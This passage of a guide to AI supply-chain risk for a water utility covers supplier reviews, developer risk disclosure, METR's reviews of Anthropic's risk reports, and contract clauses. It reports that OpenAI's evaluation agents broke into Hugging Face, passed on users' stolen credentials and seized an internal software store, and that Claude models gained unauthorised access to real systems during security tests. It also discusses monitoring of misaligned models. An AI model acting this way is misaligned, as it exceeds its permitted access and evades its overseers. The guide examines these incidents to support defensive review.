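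| Made severe alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day | How long did your last severe weekend alert wait for a human? |

A reviewer could have asked about uploaded files without the hindsight that makes such questions easy to write. Hugging Face's business is processing strangers' files, and the joint guidance had already warned about model files that run code when a program loads them. The question about weekends is also routine, and the attack ran from a Saturday to a Monday.

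A reviewer might well have found weak separation between machines, but would have been very unlikely to find the particular flaws that let the agents in. The reviewer would also have struggled to get any answers, because a platform used by more than 200,000 companies is unlikely to arrange an interview for one water utility's supplier.

Some of the weakness lay with Hugging Face's users. OpenAI's agents found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and passed them to other agents. Reviewing Hugging Face would not have revealed these credentials, but the utility can ask its supplier to search for any of the supplier's own credentials that are exposed and cancel them.

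Many operators use OpenAI's hosted models, so its part in the incident deserves the same test. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity from the agents, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software store. OpenAI took the store offline, restricted what agents could do, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

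A customer might have exposed a slow or unclear procedure by asking who at OpenAI had the power to stop a research run after a security alert, and when they had last used it. But no interview could have uncovered the agents' message board, because the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand its significance. Customers also tend to review the systems that serve them, and this incident involved research systems. OpenAI says it did not affect customer data or the company's products.

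Reviewers should take modest findings more seriously given the speed of the attack. Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive". A supplier might reasonably have taken 90 days to fix a medium-severity flaw when a skilled person had to notice it and combine it with three others to exploit it, but agents can try such combinations continuously for a whole weekend.

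A supplier that plans to investigate incidents with AI should also be able to say whether it has tried its tools on real attack data. When Hugging Face's staff sent the attack records to hosted AI models for analysis, the models' safety filters blocked the requests. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

### Subcontractors and new owners

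The supplier's own suppliers also need reviewing, but the utility usually has no right to question them. It can ask the supplier for a list of subcontractors that shows what each can access and when the supplier last checked it, and then ask to see one of those checks. A SOC 2 report may exclude subcontractors by design, so a clean report on the supplier may contain no information about the company that holds the data.

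Suppose the pump supplier declines to name the contractor that labelled its fault data, but confirms when prompted that the contractor's accounts still work eight months after the labelling ended. The utility keeps the contractor's name on its list as unknown. It records the open accounts as a finding and closes that finding only after watching a login attempt fail.

A change of owner can make a security review out of date even if the product stays the same. New owners may move data to another country, merge login systems, replace the security team or stop supporting a product that competes with their own. Salesloft bought Drift the year before the token thefts, and the intruder got into Salesloft's code account before reaching Drift's systems. This doesn't show that the purchase caused the breach, but a customer's review of Drift as an independent company would not have covered Salesloft.

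In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, promises that the platform will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. His position gives the promise some weight, but he made it in a blog post, and he can change his mind or leave. The deal links two entries on the utility's dependency list, because the company that makes most AI chips would also own the platform where the utility's supplier gets models.

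Ownership also affects who decides which models stay available. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July the platform hosted more than 6,500 models with safety restrictions removed. In October it took down one marketed for cyberattacks but left similar ones up, and it did not answer questions about the difference. Developer A's model is nothing like those, and there is no sign that Nvidia plans to remove ordinary models. But a supplier that downloads a fresh copy for every installation depends on someone else's decisions about what to host. The utility therefore asks the supplier to keep its own copy of the exact version it tested.

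A review should record who owned each important supplier on the day the review ended. If a supplier's ownership later changes, the utility need only check who now has access to the utility's data and the update service, where they are, whether the old certificates still cover the same systems, and whether the engineers who demonstrated the fixes still work there. The utility has to secure notice of a sale in the contract, as it does notice of a breach and the right to inspect, because the supplier may otherwise have no duty to disclose the sale.

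## Finding out what developers do not disclose about risk

The supplier can answer for its own security, but it knows little about the hosted model that drafts the work orders. Developer B trained that model and can change it at any time, and the utility has no contract with Developer B. The utility needs to know five things about the model:

- how Developer B estimates risk, and which harms it counts
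- what its tests covered
- what result would make it hold back or withdraw a version
- which failures it has seen and not made public
- how far its findings apply to work orders for pumps

An operator may not be able to learn about undisclosed risks from other operators. Crichton and colleagues found in 2024 that operators had well-established channels for sharing cybersecurity warnings but no equivalent for AI. It was also unclear what counted as an AI incident.

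### Why a fact may be missing

The developer may never have measured a particular risk, may have measured it and kept the result private, or may have published a result without enough detail about the method for anyone to judge it. The utility should find out which has happened, because each calls for a different response.

Pressing a developer for an answer is pointless if it never measured the thing in question. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a further set, which staff found in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million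 transcripts and found nothing else as severe. A customer who asked on 31 July how many such incidents there had been would have received an honest but wrong answer.

Safeguards can also fail without the developer noticing. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic disclosed the gap, which it had previously missed, in its August report and revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

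If a developer keeps a result private, an outsider can ask to see it in confidence. METR did so for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

When a developer reports a result, a missing method is the easiest gap to overlook because the result looks like a complete answer. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the estimate more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure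 exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was defensible, but readers could not tell from it whether the speedup was closer to 1.2 or 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by mid-July.

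### How much developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these indicators, 34 cover the data, computing and labour that went into a model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company responds to problems. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public information.

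| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |
| All 13 | 40.69 |

The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Changes to the indicators and the list of companies may explain part of the fall, but some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing and energy it used for training. It stopped doing so in 2025, though it still finished in the top group.

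IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that the latter two share nothing about their training data, the risks of their models or what they do to reduce those risks. Companies that scored in between usually publish test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None of the 13 adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its test questions. Where the overlap is large, a high test score may only show that the model was trained on the answers.

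A developer that releases its model's weights may still disclose little else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights, yet they averaged 30. The utility should remember this when it asks about Developer A's open-weight model.

The index measures disclosure, so a company could score 95 by thoroughly describing a dangerous model. Each score is also based on one flagship model per company, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 4, and newer models have since replaced these. The indicators will be more useful to an assessor than the scores, because they make a good list of questions. Several suit the hosted model well, including whether the developer publishes a change log, how long it keeps customers' data and whether it reports security incidents.

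Companies that sell mainly to businesses disclose far more than other developers, scoring about five times as many points for data, computing and other inputs in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. This may be because business customers ask for the information, although the index cannot confirm that.

### What METR learned from a confidential report

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, a 186-page report on the risks of its models as of mid-July. One part uses a series of numbered claims to argue that there is a low risk from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. For example, it claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment.

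Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the internal version of the risk report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

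A customer who read only the public report would have learned the correct rating but overestimated the monitoring. A rating that depends on the current model's limited capability may be less likely to hold for the next model than one that depends on good monitoring.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked from a single document written by Anthropic, the company under review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

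Later terms are better. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, with no company veto over publishing their risk analysis. However, the November redactions show that the right to publish a conclusion does not include the right to publish the evidence for it.

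Even if Developer B were Anthropic, none of this would help the utility much. The misalignment section mostly covers models working inside the company, and Anthropic argues there that customers' use is less likely to cause a catastrophe. A model that passed every test in the report could still make a mistake such as ordering the wrong seal.

### What the law makes developers disclose

New laws require some disclosure, but they target disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same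 time, as similar. Illinois is also the first US state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Developers sign it to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act, which imposes the underlying duties.

| Disclosure | Example | Who receives it |
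|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risk | California, New York | The public |
| Summary of the risk assessment for a new model | California | The public |
| Serious incidents | California within 15 days, New York within 72 hours, EU code within 2 days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted | A regulator |
| Full safety report on the most capable models | EU code | A regulator, sometimes with a public summary |
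| Evidence for an annual audit | Illinois, from 2028 | An independent auditor |
| Guide to a model's capabilities and limits | EU code | Companies that build the model into a product |

Incident reports go to regulators, so a utility may never hear of an incident at the developer it depends on. California will publish only anonymised, combined information about the reports. SB 53 also lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, if they describe the kind of material they removed and why.

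The document in the last row of the table is the most useful to the utility, but Developer B gives it to the supplier, because the supplier builds the model into a product. The utility can ask the supplier for a copy, and the contract can require the supplier to hand over later editions. In the fictional case, the supplier has had Developer B's guide for a year. Developer B warns in it that the model sometimes invents part numbers, but nobody has told the planners who will approve the orders.

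### Are the reasons for secrecy good ones?

Developers usually give three reasons for withholding information. Publishing how their monitoring works could help someone evade it, publishing their methods could help competitors, and publishing certain test results could help people misuse a model. Anthropic gave the second reason for its November redactions, which it said were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

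All three are fair reasons to keep some details off a public website, but much weaker reasons to withhold them from an outside reviewer who has promised confidentiality. They hardly apply to most of what the utility wants to know. A competitor would gain little from learning how much notice Developer B gives before it changes a model, or how often the model gets a parts list wrong.

Confidential access addresses most of the concern about secrecy, but it is labour-intensive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's autumn assessment took about fifteen interviews and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. No water utility could do this for every model it uses, so it has to rely on someone else's review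 and trust the reviewer's judgement.

Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders should be able to check evaluators' reasoning. Cotra accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but if evaluators publish only verdicts, nobody can tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra also sees disclosure to competitors as useful, because companies need to learn the details of one another's safety methods before the industry can agree on standards, and public reports are the main way they do so.

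This is a good argument for publishing safety methods. It is less persuasive as an argument for publishing the evidence Anthropic redacted in November, which concerned how quickly a company can build better models. Competitors could use some of that evidence to speed up their own development, which is the outcome Cotra wants to avoid.

An independent auditor can only check a claim that is precise enough. Cotra thinks developers' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to audit. The utility's questions are about more ordinary matters. For example, an auditor could check whether Developer B deletes customers' requests after 30 days by looking for any that are older.

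A summary is the easiest alternative for a developer to provide, and it can be useful if it states whether the missing material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which drew on confidential access to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to the conclusions. Developer B could offer customers something similar, such as the number of tests it ran, the types of failure it found and a statement of whether anything it left out would change the conclusions. If it refuses even that, the need for secrecy is probably not its real reason for withholding the details.

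### Recording what the utility could not find out

A known unknown is a fact that the assessors need but could not obtain, and that they record as missing. The utility sends its five questions to Developer B through the supplier and records the replies, which are invented for this example.

| Fact needed | Reply | Why it is missing | What the utility does |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Developer B estimates risk | A framework that covers only catastrophes | Not measured for ordinary errors | Estimates the cost of errors itself |
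| What the tests covered | "98% of drafts were correct," from the supplier | Published without a method | Asks for the test cases and sets the figure aside |
| What would stop a release | "We apply internal criteria." | Kept private | Asks for notice of changes and repeats its own test after each |
| Known failures | "We notify customers where the law requires it." | Kept private | Limits what the model receives |
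| How findings apply to pump work | "Customers should evaluate their own use." | Not measured | Tests the model on past jobs |

Each entry also needs the date of the reply, the name of the person who gave it, a date to ask again, and the name of the manager who agreed to proceed without the answer. If no manager is named, usually nobody takes responsibility for the missing information. Blank fields in an AI bill of materials belong in the same record. Developers may well leave some blank, since the G7 countries' list of 48 suggested fields is not mandatory (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026, *Driving AI Transparency*).

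Recording unanswered questions is useless if the scoring then treats them as low risk. Suppose an assessor rates the concern raised by each of five answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the highest, and adds up the ratings. Two developers get a 2 for every answer they give, but one answers all five questions and the other answers only two. The first totals 10 and the second totals 4, because the spreadsheet counts blanks as zero, so the developer who disclosed less looks less than half as risky. Averaging only the answered questions gives both a 2, but a developer can still avoid a bad score by not replying.

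METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report.

A blank should therefore widen the estimate and never lower it. The utility had guessed that the hosted model would cause 10 to 40 wasted visits a year, at €500 to €3,000 each, for a yearly loss of €5,000 to €120,000. If it issued 500 work orders a year and accepted the supplier's 98% figure, which nobody can check, it would expect 500 × 0.02 = 10 wasted visits. The top of the range would then fall by three-quarters, to 10 × €3,000 = €30,000.

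Instead, the utility runs 100 past jobs through the model and lets planners approve or reject the drafts as they normally would. Three wrong orders get through. With so few jobs, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5% (a 95% confidence interval), or about 3 to 43 wasted visits a year. The yearly loss is between €1,500 (3 × €500) and €129,000 (43 × €3,000). The result is consistent with the supplier's 2% error rate, but also with a rate four times as high, so the utility keeps the wide range until it has tested more jobs.

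Testing cannot reveal the failures that Developer B has kept private, but the utility can make sure that most of them would do little damage. Keeping station addresses out of the work orders, already a condition of the light check, limits the harm from an undisclosed leak. Planners can also write a few orders by hand each month so that they can still work without the model if it suddenly gets worse.

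These precautions are enough for the work orders, and the utility can keep its light check on the hosted model. The overnight alarm summaries, which the utility's existing display software gets from the same developer, need stronger precautions because a summary that left out one alarm could hide a failing station until morning. Until Developer B says more about its failures, the utility has its night staff read the original alarm list.

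## Writing the contract

By this stage the utility wants several things from its supplier, including warning before a model changes, notice of a breach or a sale of the company, and each new edition of Developer B's guide. The supplier may not owe it any of these until a contract requires them. A contract can require the supplier to inform the utility in time to act, and can settle in advance who pays for a failure, but it can't keep an intruder out or make a model accurate.

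### What suppliers usually offer

The supplier normally starts by sending its own standard contract. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares AI suppliers' contracts with contracts for online software in general, using data from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts.

| Term in the contract | AI suppliers | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Limits the supplier's liability | 88% | 81% |
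| Limits the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Lets the supplier use customer data for more than providing the service | 92% | 63% |
| Promises that the product will match its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Mack gives no sample size, so a small difference such as 88% versus 81% means little. The differences on data and documentation are much larger, and a buyer should expect to argue about both.

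Developers of hosted models promise even less. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) examined the public documents of five developers and a hosting company and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes. The companies publish notice periods for withdrawing a model, but mostly in documentation they can edit at any time.

| Company | Stated notice for a generally available model | Notice given in a recent case |
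|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No case to compare |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months |
| Together AI (host) | 2 to 3 weeks | Unknown |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. Facchini coded the documents alone, with help from a language model. Large customers may have negotiated better terms privately.

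Paying for a service does not necessarily improve its terms. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) examined six generative AI services from an EU consumer's position. All six disclaimed any assurance about quality, availability or suitability, whether the service was free or paid. A supplier that builds its product on terms like these has no promise from the developer to pass on to the utility.

### What the law already requires

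Some operators can tell a supplier that they are legally required to include a clause. How much they can rely on this argument depends on the sector.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and drinking water | Managing security risks from direct suppliers | National laws were due by October 2024 |
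| DORA, an EU regulation on digital resilience | Financial firms | Specific clauses in technology contracts | January 2025 |
| NERC CIP-013, a North American grid standard | Operators of higher-impact grid systems | A plan for managing supplier risk when buying | October 2020 |
| EU AI Act, Article 25(4) | Companies that provide high-risk AI systems, and their component suppliers | A written agreement on information and assistance | December 2027 or August 2028 |

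DORA's contract requirements are the most detailed. It requires every technology contract to cover where the supplier processes data, how the firm gets its data back if the supplier fails, what help the supplier gives after an incident, and how either side can end the contract. For critical or important functions, the contract must also cover inspection, contingency plans and a transition period on exit. The utility is not a financial firm, but it can use these requirements as a checklist.

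NIS2 requires operators to address supplier security and encourages them to do so in contracts, but it doesn't prescribe specific clauses. CIP-013 requires a plan that covers matters such as how suppliers give notice of incidents and vulnerabilities, but it expressly excludes actual contract terms from its scope. A grid operator could therefore comply with CIP-013 even if its supplier refused every clause the operator requested.

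CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the company providing a high-risk system and those supplying its components. In the pump case, these are the supplier and Developers A and B, so the article gives the utility no rights. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended *Article 113* of the AI Act. The duty will not start until 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, which include safety components in water supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay.

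Whether the pump product counts as a safety component is debatable, so the utility asks the supplier to state its view in writing. That statement will not settle the matter, because a contract cannot change a role the Act assigns, as *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) points out. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, an organisation becomes the legal provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The utility might take on that role by using the fault scores to shut down pumps automatically.

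### Components and model changes

The sample clauses below are simplified, and a lawyer would need to adapt them. All the amounts and periods are invented.

If the supplier does not disclose what is in its product, the utility cannot tell whether a newly reported flaw affects that product. CISA advises operators to use the contract to require explicit details about AI features.

> Before delivery and after every change, the supplier will list each model, dataset, software library and outside service in the product, with its version.

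Suppliers often object that the list is a trade secret. Foley's *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, a law firm's guide, suggests three alternatives. A third party can hold the information in escrow, an outside security company can review it, or the supplier can disclose the sensitive parts under stricter confidentiality. An outside reviewer would be enough for the utility if the reviewer has to say within a day whether the product contains a particular component.

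Foley also describes a factory inspection tool that starts missing defects after the supplier updates its model. Without a record of what changed, the factory cannot tell whether the cause is a poor model or an intruder. The utility needs the same kind of record for its pumps and wants a chance to test a new model before crews rely on it.

> The supplier will give 30 days' notice of any change to a model, its instructions or its settings. It will keep the previous version for a year and will not update the operator's servers without written approval.

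The supplier replies that urgent security fixes cannot wait 30 days and that Developer B changes the hosted model without asking the supplier. Both objections are fair, so the fallback is to allow urgent fixes to the software around the on-site models at a day's notice, but not changes to the models themselves. For the hosted model, the supplier agrees to use a dated version where Developer B offers one and to forward Developer B's notices within two working days.

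Even a dated version may change in some ways. The firmest promise Facchini found, Anthropic's, does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. The utility will therefore keep repeating its own tests of the work orders whether or not it receives a notice.

### Warnings about flaws and unsafe advice

A typical breach clause covers stolen data but may not require the supplier to report that someone altered the fault-prediction model, or that the on-site language model sometimes produces instructions for technicians to skip a safety step. Koley Jessen's *AI Contracting*, another law firm's guide, recommends requiring notice of incidents that affect the integrity of models or data. CISA adds that suppliers should disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, even without a security flaw.

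> The supplier will notify the operator within 24 hours of reasonably suspecting a security incident, a serious vulnerability, an altered model or dataset, or a fault that could produce unsafe advice.

The supplier will usually object that it will know very little after 24 hours and may raise a false alarm. The utility can accept a short first message identifying the affected component and whether to switch it off, followed by a fuller report after 72 hours. A supplier selling in the EU should already be able to work this fast because, since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report exploited vulnerabilities to authorities within 24 hours.

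An example shows what the utility loses if it accepts a 72-hour deadline for the first message. Suppose an intruder has used the update service to install a false fault-prediction model, and the supplier's engineers first suspect this at 09:00 on Monday. The utility switches the model off as soon as it hears, then needs six hours to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report under NIS2.

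| | 24-hour notice | 72-hour notice |
|---|---|---|
| Utility hears and switches the model off | Tuesday 09:00 | Thursday 09:00 |
| Hourly scores for 150 pumps since the supplier's first suspicion | 150 × 24 = 3,600 | 150 × 72 = 10,800 |
| Utility concludes that the incident is significant | Tuesday 15:00 | Thursday 15:00 |
| Early warning due to the authorities | Wednesday 15:00 | Friday 15:00 |
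| Fuller notification due | Friday 15:00 | Sunday 15:00 |

The utility can meet its legal deadlines in both columns. NIS2 requires an operator to give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both periods start when the operator becomes aware, so a slow supplier does not by itself put the utility in breach, but it does leave the utility relying on a false model for two more days.

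Under the EU's detailed rules for cloud companies and other digital providers, a provider that receives a warning must assess it promptly, and becomes "aware" when it is reasonably certain that a significant incident has occurred. These rules do not bind a water utility, but they are a sensible guide. By that standard, the utility cannot delay the start of the reporting period by leaving the supplier's email unread. If its own technicians find the false model on Monday evening, the period may start before the supplier has sent anything.

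Other sectors have less time to report incidents. A financial firm under DORA must send its first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Under NERC CIP-008, a separate grid standard, operators must report an incident within one hour of determining that it is reportable.

The event that starts the deadline for the supplier to report a breach matters as much as the number of hours allowed. Suppose the supplier suspects an intruder on Monday at 09:00 but only confirms it on Friday at 09:00. A clause requiring notice within 24 hours of confirmation would produce a warning by Saturday morning, while one requiring notice within 72 hours of suspicion would produce it by Thursday morning, two days sooner despite the longer limit.

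### The utility's data

Many AI suppliers claim broad rights over customer data, so the utility should expect to find such a clause in the first draft. The supplier could then use readings from the utility's pumps to train a model that it sells to others. CISA warns that a model trained on such readings may preserve them in statistical form long after the operator would have discarded them.

> The supplier may use the operator's data only to run the product for the operator. It may not train any model on that data without separate written consent.

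The supplier will say that pooled readings improve fault prediction for every customer, which is a reasonable argument because the model on offer learned from other utilities' pumps. The utility could agree to share readings without station names, for the fault-prediction model only, and keep the right to withdraw them before the next training run. Withdrawal would not remove what earlier versions of the model had learned.

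The contract should also specify where the data goes. A supplier may have to obey a foreign government's orders about data it holds, and support staff abroad may be able to read files stored in the buyer's country.

> The supplier will store, process and view the operator's data only in the countries listed in this contract, including during remote support.

Cloud companies object that they move work between data centres to keep services running. A workable fallback is to fix the country where data is stored, allow brief processing elsewhere within a named region, and give the utility the right to end the contract before any new country is added. These terms would not protect data held locally by a company that a foreign government can compel to hand it over, which is another reason to keep station addresses out of the work orders.

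### Inspections and subcontractors

The supplier's clean audit report did not cover its update service, and without a right to inspect, the utility can only ask politely.

> Once a year, and after any serious incident, the operator or an auditor it chooses may examine the systems, records and staff involved in providing the product.

A supplier with 100 customers does not want 100 inspections a year, and some of its records will concern other customers. It could instead pay for one independent audit and share the report with all customers, provided that the audit covers the update service. The utility should give up its annual visit before it gives up its right to inspect after an incident, when the supplier has most reason to be vague.

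An inspection right that covers only the supplier would exclude the labelling contractor and both developers. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which proposes contract terms for AI in public spaces, extends review rights to any supplier whose work is material to the system. National Law Review advises customers to seek approval rights over subcontractors that handle their data, and to make the supplier responsible for what those subcontractors do.

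> The supplier will require its subcontractors to meet the same duties of notice, security, data use and inspection. It is responsible for their failures as if they were its own.

The supplier can probably impose this on the labelling contractor, but not on Developer B, whose standard terms may conflict with it. The worst outcome would be the supplier signing anyway and hoping nobody checks. The utility instead asks for a list of every duty Developer B has not accepted, and adds those gaps to its record of known unknowns. The supplier remains responsible for what it controls, such as forwarding notices and limiting what it sends to the hosted model.

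### Switching the AI off and running without the supplier

Many of these clauses depend on the supplier to act, but an off switch is a protection the utility can use by itself. CISA recommends that operators control when AI features run.

> The operator may switch off any AI feature at any time without the supplier's help. Doing so will not affect the operator's access to its data or to the product's other functions.

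Here the supplier objects that the AI features are the product and that it cannot refund customers every time they switch one off. The utility can keep paying during short interruptions, as long as it can switch off each model separately and still see the raw sensor readings. The utility should test both before signing, because a contractual right to switch off a model is useless if the supplier never built a way to do it.

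The on-site models could also stop working if the product regularly contacts the supplier to check its licence. An outage in the supplier's cloud, or a dispute over an unpaid invoice, would then disable software on the utility's own server.

> The on-site models will keep working for at least 90 days without any connection to the supplier.

Suppliers use licence checks to prevent unpaid use, so they may resist a long period without one. A licence file that the utility renews by hand every quarter would serve the same purpose. The hosted model cannot work offline under any contract terms.

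### When a model becomes unavailable

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department shows that a model can become unavailable to a customer for reasons unrelated to its performance. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude to run lethal autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused this term on 26 February.

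On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September.

The courts have so far disagreed. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that a parallel designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, considering a different legal power, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. In the majority's view, the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block authorised national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

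Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably hear the case.

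The exclusion concerns defence work, but a supplier with both military and civilian customers might find it simplest to remove an excluded model from its whole product. The dispute began with a clause about permitted uses. The utility should read Developer B's usage rules before signing, because its supplier cannot permit a use that Developer B does not allow.

Customers can lose a model without such an order. Facchini records that Anthropic's Fable line was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026. Planners could write work orders by hand for those 19 days but would not want to do it for a year.

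> If a model becomes unavailable for any reason, the supplier will provide a tested replacement within 30 days. If the supplier does not, the operator may end the contract without penalty.

The supplier can prepare for interruptions caused by courts, governments or other companies, though it will object that it cannot take responsibility for them. As a fallback, it agrees to run another developer's model on the utility's 100 past jobs once a year and report the results, and to charge nothing for work-order drafting while the service is down.

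### Leaving the supplier

The utility would need months to rebuild its inspection crews, so a supplier that could end the service with 30 days' notice would have a strong bargaining position at renewal. The supplier might also go bankrupt, or be sold and stop supporting the product.

> When this contract ends for any reason, the supplier will continue the service for up to 12 months at the current price. It will return the operator's data in a documented format and then delete its copies.

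A supplier may reasonably stop serving a customer that does not pay, and a bankrupt supplier may be unable to serve anyone. The fallback for the on-site product is escrow, in which a third party holds the model files, software and installation instructions and releases them to the utility if the supplier fails or abandons the product. Before relying on the escrow copy, the utility should install the product from it once on a spare server, so that it finds any omission, such as a missing password, before the supplier goes bankrupt.

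The same part of the contract should require a supplier that is being sold to notify the customer, and should let the customer end the contract if the new owner fails a security review. Companies often have to keep sale negotiations secret, so notice on the day of the public announcement is a realistic fallback.

### Who pays for a failure

Suppose the supplier's standard contract limits its liability to one year's fees, which are €60,000. The utility estimates that one missed pump failure could cost €2 million, so the supplier would cover 3% of the loss even if everyone agreed it was at fault.

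> The supplier will pay for losses caused by its breach of this contract, up to €2 million a year, or up to €10 million if the breach involves its update service. It will carry insurance for these amounts.

The supplier replies that predictions are sometimes wrong, that a human planner approves the orders, and that no insurer would cover it for every broken pump. Thoughtriver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026) suggests that this will be the hardest argument to win. It lists accuracy promises and liability for invented answers among the provisions still in dispute. Disclosure, limits on data use, audit rights and incident notice are among those it lists as becoming standard.

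The utility should therefore concentrate on what the supplier controls. It can accept a low liability limit for a wrong prediction that isn't the supplier's fault and insist on a high one for a late warning, forbidden use of data or an insecure update service. It can also replace a general promise of accuracy with a measurable one, for example that the fault-prediction model will catch at least 45 of 50 past faults in an acceptance test, with a refund if it fails.

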